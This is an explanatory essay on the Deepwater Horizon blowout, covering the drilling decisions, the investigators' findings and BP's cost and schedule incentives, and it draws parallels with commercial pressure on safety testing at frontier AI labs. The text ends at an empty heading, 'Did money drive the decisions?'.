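# Commercial pressure in frontier AI labs and the lessons of the Deepwater Horizon blowout

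## What happened at the Macondo well, and why compare it with AI development?

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 49 miles off the coast of Louisiana, had a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas. The oil and gas reached the Deepwater Horizon, the floating rig working above the well, where the gas caught fire. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 16, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *DEEPWATER HORIZON*, a guide to the official investigations. The rig sank two days later. The oil spill was the largest in US history, lasting 87 days before engineers capped the well.

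In May 2010 President Barack Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (the National Commission) to find the causes and recommend reforms. It reported in January 2011 that the blowout had been preventable, and that the mistakes behind it revealed systematic failures in how the companies managed risk.

### The companies and the regulator

In March 2008, BP, a British oil company, paid a little over $34 million for the exclusive right to drill in a nine-square-mile block of the Gulf. It bought the lease from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that leased offshore tracts and collected the revenue, and also regulated drilling safety. BP knew little about the block's geology, and Macondo was its first well there.

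BP held the lease, which made it the operator, the company that designs a well and is responsible for it. Contractors did most of the physical work. Of the 126 people on the rig on the day of the blowout, only seven were BP employees, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the National Commission's companion volume on the causes. Two of the seven were "well site leaders", who took 12-hour shifts directing the work and keeping in touch with BP's engineers in Houston. Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed 79 of the people aboard. Halliburton, an oilfield services company, designed and pumped the cement, and its subsidiary Sperry Drilling supplied the staff who monitored data from the well. BP was paying Transocean $533,495 a day for the rig. Fuel, supplies and other services brought BP's total cost to about $1 million a day.

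### How drillers keep a deepwater well under control

Oil and gas sit in the pores of buried rock, squeezed by the weight of everything above them. Drillers call the pressure of these fluids pore pressure. In deepwater reservoirs it can exceed 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and the Macondo reservoir lay more than 13,000 feet below a seafloor that was about 5,000 feet underwater. Once a drill reaches such rock, the oil and gas will rush up the hole unless something holds them back.

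During drilling, a dense manufactured fluid called mud pushes back against the oil and gas in the rock. The crew pumps it down the drill pipe and out through the bit, and it returns to the rig through the space around the pipe, carrying crushed rock with it. The column of mud also presses on the rock at the bottom of the well. That pressure in psi is roughly 0.052 times the mud's density in pounds per gallon times the column's height in feet, so engineers adjust it by making the mud heavier or lighter. The crew has to keep the pressure between two limits. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, which is called a kick. If it is too heavy, its pressure exceeds the fracture pressure, and the rock cracks and mud drains into the cracks.

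At Macondo, the pressure needed to hold back the reservoir was almost enough to crack the rock. On April 9, at 18,193 feet below sea level, the mud cracked the rock and stopped returning to the surface. The crew plugged the cracks with 172 barrels of thick fluid. BP's engineers still needed mud of about 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold back the reservoir. But moving mud presses harder than still mud, and they calculated that further drilling would put as much pressure on the rock as still mud of nearly 14.5 pounds per gallon, enough to risk cracking it again. They stopped at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200.

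A deeper well needs heavier mud, and eventually the mud needed at the bottom is too heavy for the rock higher up to bear. At that point the crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and cements it in place before drilling deeper through a narrower hole. They pump the cement down the inside of the casing and up into the gap between steel and rock, where it should harden into a seal. Because this happens miles away, the crew can't see the result and has to judge it from pump pressures and how much fluid comes back.

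The last defense is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves more than five stories tall that sits on the wellhead at the seafloor. Some of its parts close around the drill pipe. One, the blind shear ram, can cut through the pipe and seal the well completely. The rams take between 40 seconds and a minute to close, and they cannot stop gas that has already passed them. Gas also expands as it rises, and at Macondo a barrel of it at the wellhead could swell more than a hundredfold on the way up to the rig. A crew that catches a kick early can usually pump it out with heavier mud, but it has fewer options the longer it waits.

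### April 20, 2010

By mid-April BP had concluded that the reservoir was worth producing. The Deepwater Horizon's remaining job was temporary abandonment, which meant sealing the well so that the rig could leave and a cheaper one could come later to produce the oil. The National Commission reconstructed what followed in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of its final report.

Halliburton's team finished pumping the cement for the last string of casing at 12:40 a.m. The job used only about 60 barrels of cement, which contained nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter because everyone feared cracking the fragile rock again. As much fluid came back as had gone in. BP and Halliburton took that as success, but the cement had not sealed off the reservoir. The matching volumes were good evidence only that no cement had leaked into the rock.

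The plan for the rest of the day was to test the well, replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level, and then set another cement plug. The mud weighed 14.0 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs about 8.6, so the swap would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or 2,350 psi. The remaining fluid could then no longer hold back the reservoir by itself, and the cement at the bottom would have to do it until the new plug was set.

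At noon the crew pumped the well up to 2,500 psi, and the pressure held for 30 minutes. This showed that the casing was sound but did not test the cement at the bottom. For that they needed a negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well and watches for leaks into it. If the cement is good, the pressure drops to zero and stays there.

The crew began the test at 5 p.m., with a valve in the blowout preventer closed to keep the weight of the mud off the well. When they opened the drill pipe to release the pressure, it fell only to 266 psi, and when they shut the pipe, it jumped to 1,262 psi. Fluid was leaking past the closed valve, so they tightened it and tried again. This time the pressure fell to zero, then climbed to at least 773 psi. On the third attempt it fell to zero and climbed to 1,400 psi.

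Both BP well site leaders later said that Jason Anderson, a Transocean drilling supervisor, explained the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe as a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on the rubber valve and, through it, on the fluid below. Anderson died that night, so he never gave his own account. Donald Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, asked for a second test on the kill line, a separate pipe running from the rig to the blowout preventer. The pressure in that line went to zero and stayed there for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure. Nobody seems to have settled why they did not, and at 8 p.m. the men declared the test a success.

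The National Commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have produced the 1,400 psi. Thick fluid clogging the other line may have caused its zero reading. A separate inquiry by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), found that trying to bleed off the drill pipe once more at the end of the test would likely have revealed the connection to the reservoir.

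At 8:02 the crew began pumping seawater to push out the remaining mud. By about 8:50 the column had become too light, and oil and gas started to enter the well. The pressure in the drill pipe should have kept falling as seawater replaced mud, but from about 9:01 it rose, although the pumps were running at a constant rate. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes to check the returning fluid for traces of oil before dumping it overboard. No one appears to have noticed that the pressure rose by about 250 psi while the pumps were off.

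At about 9:30 the driller, Dewey Revette, noticed an odd pressure difference between the drill pipe and the kill line, and the crew shut off the pumps to investigate. The drill pipe pressure then rose 550 psi in five and a half minutes. Revette had a crew member bleed it off, and it started climbing again, but he and Anderson did not close the well. It is hard to say why, because Revette also died and the more complete of the rig's two sets of instrument data sank with the rig.

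Mud began spewing onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43. The crew closed one of the preventer's rubber valves and routed the flow into a separator built to remove small amounts of gas from mud. The flow quickly overwhelmed it. The first explosion came at about 9:49. On the bridge, a supervisor pushed the button that should have cut the drill pipe, sealed the well and released the rig from it. The rig never disconnected, and the preventer's automatic backup also failed. The National Commission did not determine why, because forensic engineers were still examining the preventer when it published its report. The Chief Counsel's team judged that even a perfect preventer would not have saved the 11 men, because the gas was already above it when the crew acted.

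The amount of oil that escaped remains in dispute. Government scientists estimated that the well leaked 62,000 barrels a day at first and 4.9 million in total, of which containment crews captured about 800,000, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well*. The department's later *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* put the uncertainty in the total at about 10 percent either way. In January 2015 Carl Barbier, the federal judge who tried the civil case, found that 4 million barrels had been released, or 3.19 million after subtracting the oil collected. BP had argued for 3.26 million and 2.45 million, according to a press extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2015). The sides nearly agreed on how much the crews had captured, so the dispute was over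 the flow from the well. Barbier acknowledged that there was "no way to know with precision" what that flow had been, as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *BP Faces Up To $13.7 Billion in Fines* (2015).

### What the National Commission did and found

The National Commission had seven members and was led by Bob Graham, a former senator, and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. It had six months from its first meeting in July 2010 to complete its work. It appointed Fred Bartlit as Chief Counsel to investigate the root causes of the blowout. His small team collected company documents, interviewed rig workers and engineers, had Chevron test cement of the kind used in the well, and questioned the companies in public over two days in November. The team could not compel testimony, so it relied on cooperation. It also let the companies see and dispute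 its preliminary findings.

The Chief Counsel's team was confident that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and it concluded that the oil and gas had almost certainly come up inside the casing. Part of the evidence dates from October 2010, when BP punched holes in the casing midway down the dead well. If oil and gas had come up the outside, heavy mud from inside the casing would have poured out through the holes. Almost nothing moved, because the space outside still held the mud that the crew had left there before the blowout. BP's and Transocean's investigators also favored the inside route, while Halliburton continued to argue for other paths. The team thought the exact reason the cement failed might never be known.

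The National Commission's larger finding was that every technical failure could be traced to management. BP kept changing its plans until the last minute without properly assessing the new risks, the three companies failed to pass on information to people who could have used it, and BP did not supervise its contractors adequately. The Commission added that these failures were not the acts of a few rogue individuals and might well happen again without reform. It also blamed the government, because MMS lacked both the rules and the trained staff to catch the mistakes. It found that individual decisions had each raised the risk, but that nobody could say precisely how much each had contributed.

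The civil court's job was instead to assign legal fault, and it put more of the blame on BP. AFP (2014) reported that in September 2014 Judge Barbier found BP grossly negligent and 67 percent responsible, with Transocean 30 percent responsible and Halliburton 3 percent.

### Why people compare it with AI

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training means adjusting a large neural network, over weeks or months in large data centers, until it can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks. Before releasing a model, a lab tests how it behaves and what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Staff then decide whether the model needs more protections, more testing or a delay. The large labs publish safety frameworks, which are policies that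 set out the tests and protections a model needs before further training or release. For the most part, the company that wants to release the model also runs the tests and judges the results.

Frontier AI development resembles deepwater drilling in several ways, though these may not lead to the same failures. In both industries the most feared accidents are rare and very large, so a run of good years is weak evidence that the safety margin (the time, testing and protection beyond what is needed if all goes well) is still there. Delay is also expensive in both. An idle day on the Deepwater Horizon cost BP about as much as a working one, and a lab that holds a model back for another month of testing gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up. In both, much of the expertise is in the industry itself. The National Commission described a "deepening deficit of technical expertise" in federal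 oversight of drilling, while the industry drilled increasingly difficult wells. Many of the people who best understand how to build and test a frontier model work for the companies that sell one.

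## Which decisions at Macondo saved time and raised the risk?

The Chief Counsel's team listed nine decisions that raised the risk at Macondo while potentially saving time, and judged that a less risky alternative was available in every case. Seven of the nine saved time, and the team could not tell whether the other two did. People onshore made seven of the nine decisions, and the men on the rig made two. The alternatives in the table draw on the fuller accounts elsewhere in the team's report.

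| Decision | Safer alternative | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers, devices that hold casing in the middle of the hole | Wait for the supplier to make more | Yes | BP onshore |
| Not waiting for stability tests of the foamed cement, or not redesigning it | Wait for the results or change the recipe | Yes | Halliburton, and perhaps BP, onshore |
| Not running a cement evaluation log, an inspection of the cement with sound waves | Run the log | Yes | BP onshore |
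| Using leftover crack-plugging fluid as the buffer between mud and seawater | Use an ordinary buffer fluid and ship the leftovers ashore | Yes | BP onshore |
| Removing mud from the riser, the wide pipe between rig and wellhead, before setting the next cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Setting that plug in seawater, 3,000 feet below the seafloor | Set it higher up, or in mud | Unclear | BP onshore, with MMS approval |
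| Adding no other barriers during temporary abandonment | Add another plug or heavier mud | Yes | BP onshore |
| Not investigating the odd results of the negative pressure test | Repeat the test or ask Houston for advice | Yes | BP, and perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypassing the mud tanks and doing other jobs while replacing the mud | Measure all returning fluid and postpone the other jobs | Yes | Transocean, and perhaps BP, on the rig |

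The team chose these examples knowing how the story ended, and did not compare them with the occasions when BP took the slower or more expensive course. For example, BP gave up about 1,800 feet of planned drilling when the mud threatened to crack the rock again. So the table is weak evidence that BP always preferred speed, and it gives little information about how each choice looked at the time. It also leaves out the earlier choice of casing type, which made the cement job harder.

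### The long string

After the rock cracked on April 9, BP's engineers had to choose the last string of casing. Their original design used a "long string", a continuous steel pipe from the wellhead on the seafloor to the bottom of the well. The alternative was a "liner", a shorter pipe that hangs from the casing above it. Another rig would later have connected the liner to the wellhead, adding two barriers against oil and gas rising outside the casing.

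Early computer simulations suggested that Halliburton could not reliably cement a long string, so the engineers switched to a liner. Some people at BP resisted the change, according to the National Commission. A BP cementing expert then found errors in the inputs, and the corrected simulation indicated that a long string could be cemented reliably after all. The engineers chose it on April 14. They wanted to keep to the original design and avoid an extra seal that might leak. They also worried that a liner would eventually trap fluid outside the casing, where the heat of oil production could make it expand and crush the pipe. BP had lost a well to that kind of pressure in 1999. The long string would also save $7 million to $10 million when BP came back to finish the well.

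A long string is harder to cement than a liner because the cement travels through more casing and picks up more mud from its walls. The crew also can't easily rotate the pipe, which would help clear mud out of the cement's way. Pumping takes more pressure, and the rock at Macondo could withstand little extra pressure. With a liner, the engineers could have relied on a mechanical seal at its top, pumped more cement, accepted some cracking of the rock and made repairs later. To repair the cement around a long string, a crew must blast holes in the casing and force more cement through them, which can take several days.

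Even so, operators in the Gulf use the long string routinely, and BP may have been right that it lasts better. The Chief Counsel's team did not consider the design a mistake in itself, but criticized the engineers because they seemed to look for a way to make it work instead of asking which design best suited a difficult cement job. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council added that a liner might have made the negative pressure test simpler to run and interpret.

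BP used less cement, pumped it slowly and had Halliburton lighten it with nitrogen to keep the pressure on the rock down. BP's guidelines called for 1,000 feet of cement above the highest zone that might leak, unless engineers planned to check the cement with sound waves. The Macondo team planned for 503 feet, three more than MMS required. The crew also pumped only about 350 barrels of mud through the well to clean it before cementing. Halliburton had recommended bringing the mud at the bottom all the way back to the rig, which would have taken 2,760 barrels and up to 12 hours. BP later pointed out that the crew had done this on April 16, before lowering the casing. These measures lowered the risk that the rock would crack but raised the risk that the cement would not seal.

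### Too few centralizers

If casing leans to one side of the hole, cement flows up the wide side and leaves mud in the narrow side. Oil and gas can later travel through that mud. Centralizers prevent this by holding the casing away from the rock.

BP's September 2009 plan implied at least 16 centralizers on the last string of casing, and its January 2010 plan at least 11. On March 31, Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more. The crew did not start lowering the casing until April 18, so there was time to make them, but BP settled for six.

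The simulation that had supported using the long string assumed that the casing would be well centered. On April 15 Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked in BP's Houston offices, ran it again with six centralizers, using measurements of the actual hole. This time it predicted channels of mud in the cement, with less channeling if ten centralizers were used and less still with 21. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, was out of the office, so a colleague, Gregg Walz, got permission from Guide's superior to fly 15 more centralizers to the rig.

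The extra centralizers turned out to have separate collars to hold them in place, a design that had recently given BP problems. Guide feared that the pieces would come loose, snag and leave the casing stuck partway down. He also noted that the centralizers would take ten hours to install. On April 16 he decided not to use them, and Walz agreed.

Guide's worry was reasonable, because stuck casing is a serious problem. But BP did not consult the Weatherford technician who had flown out to supervise the installation, and it did not ask Halliburton to simulate the job with six centralizers in their final positions. Guide later told the Chief Counsel's team that he had at one point suggested waiting for the right kind of centralizer, and that further delay would also have carried risks. The team found no systematic comparison of those risks. BP's engineers thought the worst likely result was a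 repair job, and nobody at either company seems to have connected the number of centralizers with a blowout.

The companies still disagree about whether the shortage of centralizers mattered. Halliburton blamed it for the failure of the cement. Its main evidence was a simulation that Gagliano ran on April 18, which predicted severe gas flow. BP said the shortage probably did not contribute. The Chief Counsel's team accepted neither account. Gagliano's simulation used seven evenly spaced centralizers and the wrong reservoir pressure, and Halliburton had not produced a corrected version ten months after the blowout. But the oil and gas had to get past the cement outside the casing before they could come up the inside, and a channel of mud could have let them through. The team concluded only that using six centralizers had raised the risk.

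### The foamed cement

Foamed cement works if its nitrogen bubbles stay small and separate while it hardens. If they merge, they can leave connected holes that oil and gas can pass through. Halliburton's laboratory checked for this by making a foam meant to weigh 14.5 pounds per gallon, letting it set, and weighing the top and bottom. Both should be close to the intended density. A heavier sample means that gas escaped or that the technicians could not make a proper foam.

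| Test | Top (pounds per gallon) | Bottom (pounds per gallon) | Hours of stirring before foaming | Did BP have the result before the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 13 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0 | No |
| February 17 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2 | Yes |
| April 13 | 15.7 | 15.1 | 1.5 | No |
| April 18 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 3 | No |

The first three samples clearly failed. Halliburton argued that the February tests used a different recipe, with about twice as much of the chemical that slows setting, and that its staff had run the April 13 test incorrectly. Halliburton counted the last test as a pass. Several industry experts told the Chief Counsel's team that laboratories should not stir the cement at all before this kind of test, and that the three hours of hot stirring before the last one had made a good result more likely. Chevron ran nine tests for the National Commission, and none produced stable foam.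 The Chief Counsel's team concluded that the cement in the well was "very likely" unstable.

It is unclear whether Halliburton had the last test result when it pumped the cement. The test began at 2:15 a.m. on April 18. Halliburton first said that it took 48 hours, so it would have ended after the cement job. The company later produced evidence of an automatic notice, sent at 4:14 p.m. on April 19, that the tests were finished. That was more than three hours before pumping began, but nothing shows that anyone looked at the result in time. BP received it on April 26. Even if the test took 48 hours, waiting for it would have delayed the job by no more than about seven hours, though a redesign would presumably have taken longer.

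BP's engineers had their own reasons to wait for the stability results. In March a BP cementing expert had warned Morel that oil in the drilling mud could make the foam break down. On April 17 Morel told Gagliano that he preferred to add more of the chemical that slows setting, despite "the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen". BP went ahead without asking for the results.

These tests are only indirect evidence of what happened in the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council noted that the laboratories ran them at atmospheric pressure, so the results cannot represent foam at the bottom of the well. They suspected a different problem, because Halliburton pumped ordinary cement of 16.7 pounds per gallon in behind foam that weighed only about 6 pounds per gallon near the surface. The heavier cement probably sank into the foam and perhaps through it.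 That would have left weaker, foamed cement inside the bottom of the casing, where the plan called for solid cement.

### Skipping the cement log

BP had a team from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, on the rig to inspect the cement. The inspection would have cost about $128,000 and taken roughly eight hours of rig time. BP's engineers had decided in advance that they would need it only if mud or cement leaked into the rock during the cement job. None appeared to, and the Schlumberger team left by helicopter at about 11:15 a.m. on April 20.

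Most operators would also have put off the inspection until they came back to finish the well. The Chief Counsel's team thought BP should have done it anyway, because the cement job was unusually delicate and the crew was about to rely completely on the cement. The inspection might not have found the leak. The tools can't examine cement inside the bottom of the casing, and they work best once the cement is fully hard, which can take more than 48 hours. They might have found channels of mud higher up, outside the casing.

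### Removing the mud before adding a second barrier

The plan for temporary abandonment grew out of BP's decision to have the Deepwater Horizon install a lockdown sleeve, which fixes the top of the casing to the wellhead so that the forces of oil production cannot lift it. BP did not need the sleeve yet, and operators normally leave this job to the rig that finishes the well. But a BP team leader calculated that the Deepwater Horizon could do it 5.5 days faster, saving more than $2 million.

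The engineers decided to install the sleeve last, so that no other work could damage it. Installing it took 100,000 pounds of force, which they planned to get by hanging about 3,000 feet of drill pipe beneath it. To make room for the pipe, they moved the planned depth of the next cement plug from 933 feet below the seafloor to 3,300. They also believed cement set better in seawater than in mud, so they had the crew remove the mud down to that depth before setting the plug.

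Replacing mud with seawater lowered the pressure in the well by about 0.28 psi for each foot replaced, or 2,350 psi in total. About 1,420 psi of that came from the 5,067 feet of mud between the rig and the seafloor, which the crew would have removed anyway when the rig left. The other 930 psi came from the 3,300 feet below the seafloor. Setting the plug 933 feet below the seafloor would have reduced that part to about 260 psi.

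The order of the steps mattered more than the depth of the plug. The crew removed the mud without first setting a new plug, which left the blowout preventer as the only backup to the cement at the bottom. The preventer was open and could help only if someone noticed a kick in time to close it.

BP had considered safer versions of the plan. On April 14 Morel sent out one that set the deep plug in mud, which would have put a second barrier in the well before the seawater went in. But the negative pressure test came after the plug, so it would have checked the plug instead of the cement at the bottom. The next day he moved the test ahead of the plug and switched from mud to seawater, apparently because a well site leader had asked for it. He asked the other engineers by email whether anyone objected, and one replied, "Seems ok to me." The plan changed at least four times in nine days, and the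 Chief Counsel's team found no evidence of a formal risk assessment of any version.

BP maintains that the procedure was necessary in the circumstances. The Chief Counsel's team disagreed, partly because BP had set the sleeve with drill collars at two other wells in the Gulf. Collars are much heavier than other drill pipe, so the plugs at those wells could sit only 1,500 to 1,600 feet below the seafloor. The Deepwater Horizon had drill collars on board by April 17. Guide said the team chose heavyweight drill pipe, which is lighter than collars, because the crew had already assembled it, and that assembling the collars would have taken time and might have injured someone. BP had also paid $42,902 to keep mechanical plugs on standby, but canceled them the day before the blowout.

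### The last check

The negative pressure test was now the only check that could reveal bad cement before the crew relied on it. The crew had plenty of evidence that the test had failed. On the second attempt, they bled about 15 barrels of fluid from the drill pipe, but a sound well would have released three to five. Nobody had calculated the expected amount beforehand. After the third attempt, 1,400 psi remained, about the pressure the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well.

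The "bladder effect" could not account for the 1,400 psi reading. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if mud pressing on the rubber valve had raised the pressure below it, the extra pressure would have disappeared once the crew bled the pipe. The explanation probably persuaded the well site leaders because it came from experienced drillers who said they had seen the effect before. According to BP's interview notes, Vidrine kept bringing up the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny.

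The zero reading on the kill line made the false explanation easier to accept, and an earlier decision to avoid disposal costs may have caused that reading. Crews usually pump about 200 barrels of a fluid called spacer between the mud and seawater to keep them from mixing. BP used 454 barrels of leftover fluid designed to plug cracks in rock. On shore, BP would have had to treat the leftovers as hazardous waste, but once they had passed through the well, it could legally dump them in the sea. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone had used or tested this mixture as spacer before. Some of it leaked below the closed valve during the test and may have clogged the kill line. Frozen gas or a closed valve on the line could also have blocked it.

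The Chief Counsel's team called the mishandled test "a major contributing factor" in the blowout. It was more cautious about most of the earlier decisions because it could not tell why the cement had failed. It considered unstable foam, leftover mud and misplaced cement possible causes, and said the small volume of cement, the slow pumping and the missing centralizers had made failure more likely.

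### How the decisions combined

Some measures that protected the rock interfered with other parts of the job. The casing had two one-way valves near its bottom, meant to keep cement from flowing back inside. A tube held them open while the crew lowered the casing. To push the tube out, the crew had to pump mud at about six barrels a minute. BP's plan of April 15 called for at least eight barrels a minute to close the valves, but also for three barrels a minute to avoid cracking the rock. The crew never sustained more than 4.3. BP argues that surges closed the valves anyway, but the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council concluded that they probably failed to seal. Weatherford could easily have supplied valves that closed at a lower flow if anyone had noticed the contradiction in the plan.

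Because the engineers feared cracking the rock, they had designed the cement job to avoid losing fluid. When they lost none, they took that as proof of success and sent the inspectors home. The abandonment plan then depended entirely on cement that nobody had inspected, and the spacer may have disrupted the one test that could have revealed a bad cement job. A second plug or a sound cement job would have reduced the danger of lacking the other, but BP had given up both safety margins in decisions that its engineers considered separately.

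As far as the Chief Counsel's team could tell, nobody at BP put all the risks to the cement on one list or estimated the chance that it would fail. After Guide canceled the extra centralizers, one BP engineer wrote to another, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and predicted a good cement job. A representative of another major oil company told the team that his company would not have trusted the cement outside the casing even after a successful negative pressure test.

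People could have made these decisions without knowingly trading safety for money. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by members of a research center on catastrophic risk, criticized BP more harshly than the National Commission did and described a corporate culture of risk-taking and cost-cutting. But it acknowledged that there may be no clear evidence of a conscious decision to put costs before safety, and it found that people had considered the trade-offs safe and routine.

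## How did schedule and cost pressure reach the people deciding?

Commercial pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, costs, revenue or rivals, can affect a decision whether or not the person making it notices. At Macondo, the pressure came from the well being late and over budget, and it reached BP's engineers and supervisors largely through how the company measured their work.

BP had planned to spend $96 million on the Macondo well and had spent more than $142 million by the time of the blowout, according to the Chief Counsel's Report. It had asked its partners three times to approve more spending. The well was also at least 38 days late, and it ranked in the worst tenth of comparable wells for both speed and cost. Other figures are higher. In a letter to BP's chief executive, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) counted 43 days from the date the rig was due at its next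 well. In his ruling on who was at fault, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014), Judge Barbier put the delay at 54 days and the overrun at $60 million.

Some of the delay was bad luck. Hurricane Ida damaged the first rig on the well, the Marianas, in November 2009, and drilling did not resume until the Deepwater Horizon took over in February. On March 8 the well kicked and the rock collapsed around the drill pipe. The crew had to cut the pipe with explosives and drill around it. Each extra day cost about $1 million, and BP also needed the rig elsewhere. It was due at the Nile well and then at Kaskida, where BP had to start drilling by May 16 or risk losing the lease.

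### How BP measured its drillers

BP's engineers began each well by estimating how long every task should take. For the Deepwater Horizon, they drew on a database of the rig's fastest times. Each day during drilling, BP gave the crew a target time for each task, recorded the actual time, and compared it with what it called the "Best of the Best" data. A spreadsheet accounted for all of the rig's time, with a short explanation for any that BP considered unproductive. BP also tracked the cost of about 10,000 items at Macondo, from a $15 cargo box to a day's rent for the rig.

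BP's guidance told engineers to aim for the "technical limit", the time a well would take if everything worked perfectly. BP did not expect them to reach it yet, but wanted them to get there as soon as possible. This target is hard to reconcile with safety margins, because every hour spent on them counts as lost time. The Chief Counsel's team thought the target could lead engineers to treat backups as waste. They might see a cement log as unnecessary when the crew was about to run a pressure test anyway, or another plug as inefficient when there was already cement at the bottom of the well.

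BP's measures of drilling speed and cost affected people's pay. Senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries above $200,000, and BP based the bonuses partly on performance evaluations. Its priorities for Gulf drilling included days per 10,000 feet drilled and spending against the approved budget. John Guide, the wells team leader who turned down the extra centralizers, had noted in an earlier evaluation that one of his wells took 32 days per 10,000 feet. Macondo took about 70. Guide's 2009 evaluation praised him for having "championed the every dollar counts culture". Early in 2010 David Sims, Guide's manager, listed finishing wells within target times as the top priority for both of them.

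BP evaluated safety too, and put it first on the forms. But it measured it by counting injuries and safety meetings, which are poor guides to process safety, the prevention of rare, very large accidents. A crew can avoid injuries for years while its managers accept a growing risk of a blowout. BP did not track how its engineers' decisions changed that risk. Its risk register for Macondo listed what might go wrong and how that would affect time and cost, but not safety. The Chief Counsel's team found no sign that anyone used the register once drilling began.

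BP told employees in its code of conduct to stop work if they had safety concerns, and promised not to tolerate retaliation against them. In mid-2009 Guide's supervisor also wrote that he needed to bring his safety performance up to the level of his drilling performance. But staff got much better feedback about speed than about safety. An engineer who added ten hours of work could see the delay in the next day's figures, but nobody would ever know if those hours had prevented a blowout. An engineer who skipped the work looked efficient and, because blowouts are rare, would nearly always seem to have been right.

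### Why late changes escaped review

BP did have a strict review process, but it ended when drilling began. The company divided a well project into five stages: Appraise and Select, when engineers chose a site; Define, when they designed the well and obtained permits; Execute, when they drilled and completed it; and Review. Before a project could enter Define or Execute, specialists from outside the team had to examine the plans and how they balanced risk and value. BP required no such review during Execute. It left whether to do a formal risk analysis largely to the team, particularly the wells team leader. At Macondo that was Guide, whom BP was also evaluating on speed and cost.

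Another procedure, management of change, did continue during Execute. It required a risk analysis, a plan for reducing the risks, and approval, but it applied only when the team departed from the approved well plan, not to working procedures such as temporary abandonment. The Macondo team used it three times after the Deepwater Horizon took over: to change the size of one casing string, to stop drilling early, and to choose the long string over a liner. Some of the team thought even the long string did not need it, because the original plan had included one. The decisions about centralizers, the cement recipe and the abandonment procedure never went through it.

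As a result, the team could drop a check without justifying it to anyone outside it. The second-to-last version of the abandonment procedure had two negative pressure tests, and the final version had one, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011), a summary from Bartlit's law firm. One expert thought the test BP dropped would have been harder to misread.

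BP reviewed Macondo most strictly before work began and relaxed the review during the Execute stage, when delay was far more expensive and the temptation to save time was strongest. Its daily spending on Macondo had been as low as $6,300 during planning in 2009, and on March 17, 2010, it exceeded $4 million. The early reviews could not settle the dangerous questions in advance, because the rock turned out to be weaker than expected and the engineers had to keep revising their plans. Almost every decision that the Chief Counsel's team linked to the blowout came during Execute.

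An internal BP review in 2008 found that the company's engineers and operating staff in the Gulf did not fully understand the major hazards and were missing warning signs before incidents. BP introduced stronger procedures in 2010, too late for the Macondo well.

Judge Barbier was less critical of the system. He found that BP's process safety program covered the well, and that the evidence did not show the program was defective or caused the blowout. He was deciding whether the trial evidence proved legal fault, while the Chief Counsel's team was looking for weaknesses that a company could fix, so the two may disagree less than it seems. Still, his finding is a reason to treat the gap in BP's reviews as a plausible but unproven contributor to the accident.

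### What ten hours of delay was worth

The ten hours needed to install the extra centralizers would have cost about $222,000 in rent for the rig, at $533,000 a day. BP's bill for the spill eventually reached about $65 billion, according to Marine Technology News' *BP Deepwater Horizon Costs Balloon to $65 Billion* (2018). A precaution pays for itself if it costs less than the price of the accident multiplied by the reduction in the chance of the accident. The break-even point is therefore:

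$222,000 ÷ $65,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000034, or about 1 in 290,000

If installing the centralizers cut the chance of a blowout by more than that, the delay was worth it for BP on financial grounds alone. Less favorable assumptions, using the full cost of about $1 million a day and only the $44.0 billion that BP (2016) estimated it would lose after tax, raise the required reduction to about 1 in 106,000, which is still tiny. By the original figures, a measure that cut the chance of a blowout by 1 in 1,000 would have been worth $65 million to BP. That would pay for 65 days at the full daily cost, which is longer than any estimate of the entire delay at Macondo.

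This calculation relies on a bill that nobody could have predicted in April 2010, and it includes no value for the 11 men's lives beyond what BP paid. It also leaves out any danger the precaution itself might have created, such as the stuck casing that Guide feared. And if more centralizers would not have changed the chance of a blowout, the ten hours would have had no benefit. Barbier found that the shortage of centralizers did not cause the cement to fail.

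The cement log may be a better example, because Barbier found that it would have shown the cement was in the wrong place. Gregg Walz of BP estimated that the log would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000, including the Schlumberger team's time. Adding 12 hours of rig time at the full daily cost brings the total to a little over $1 million and the break-even point to about 1 in 63,000. The Chief Counsel's team was less sure that the log would have caught the problem, but even a fairly unreliable log would have been worth the money.

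Nobody at BP appears to have made a calculation like this. The engineers knew what each hour of delay would cost but had no estimate of the chance of a blowout to weigh against it.

### Did money drive the decisions?

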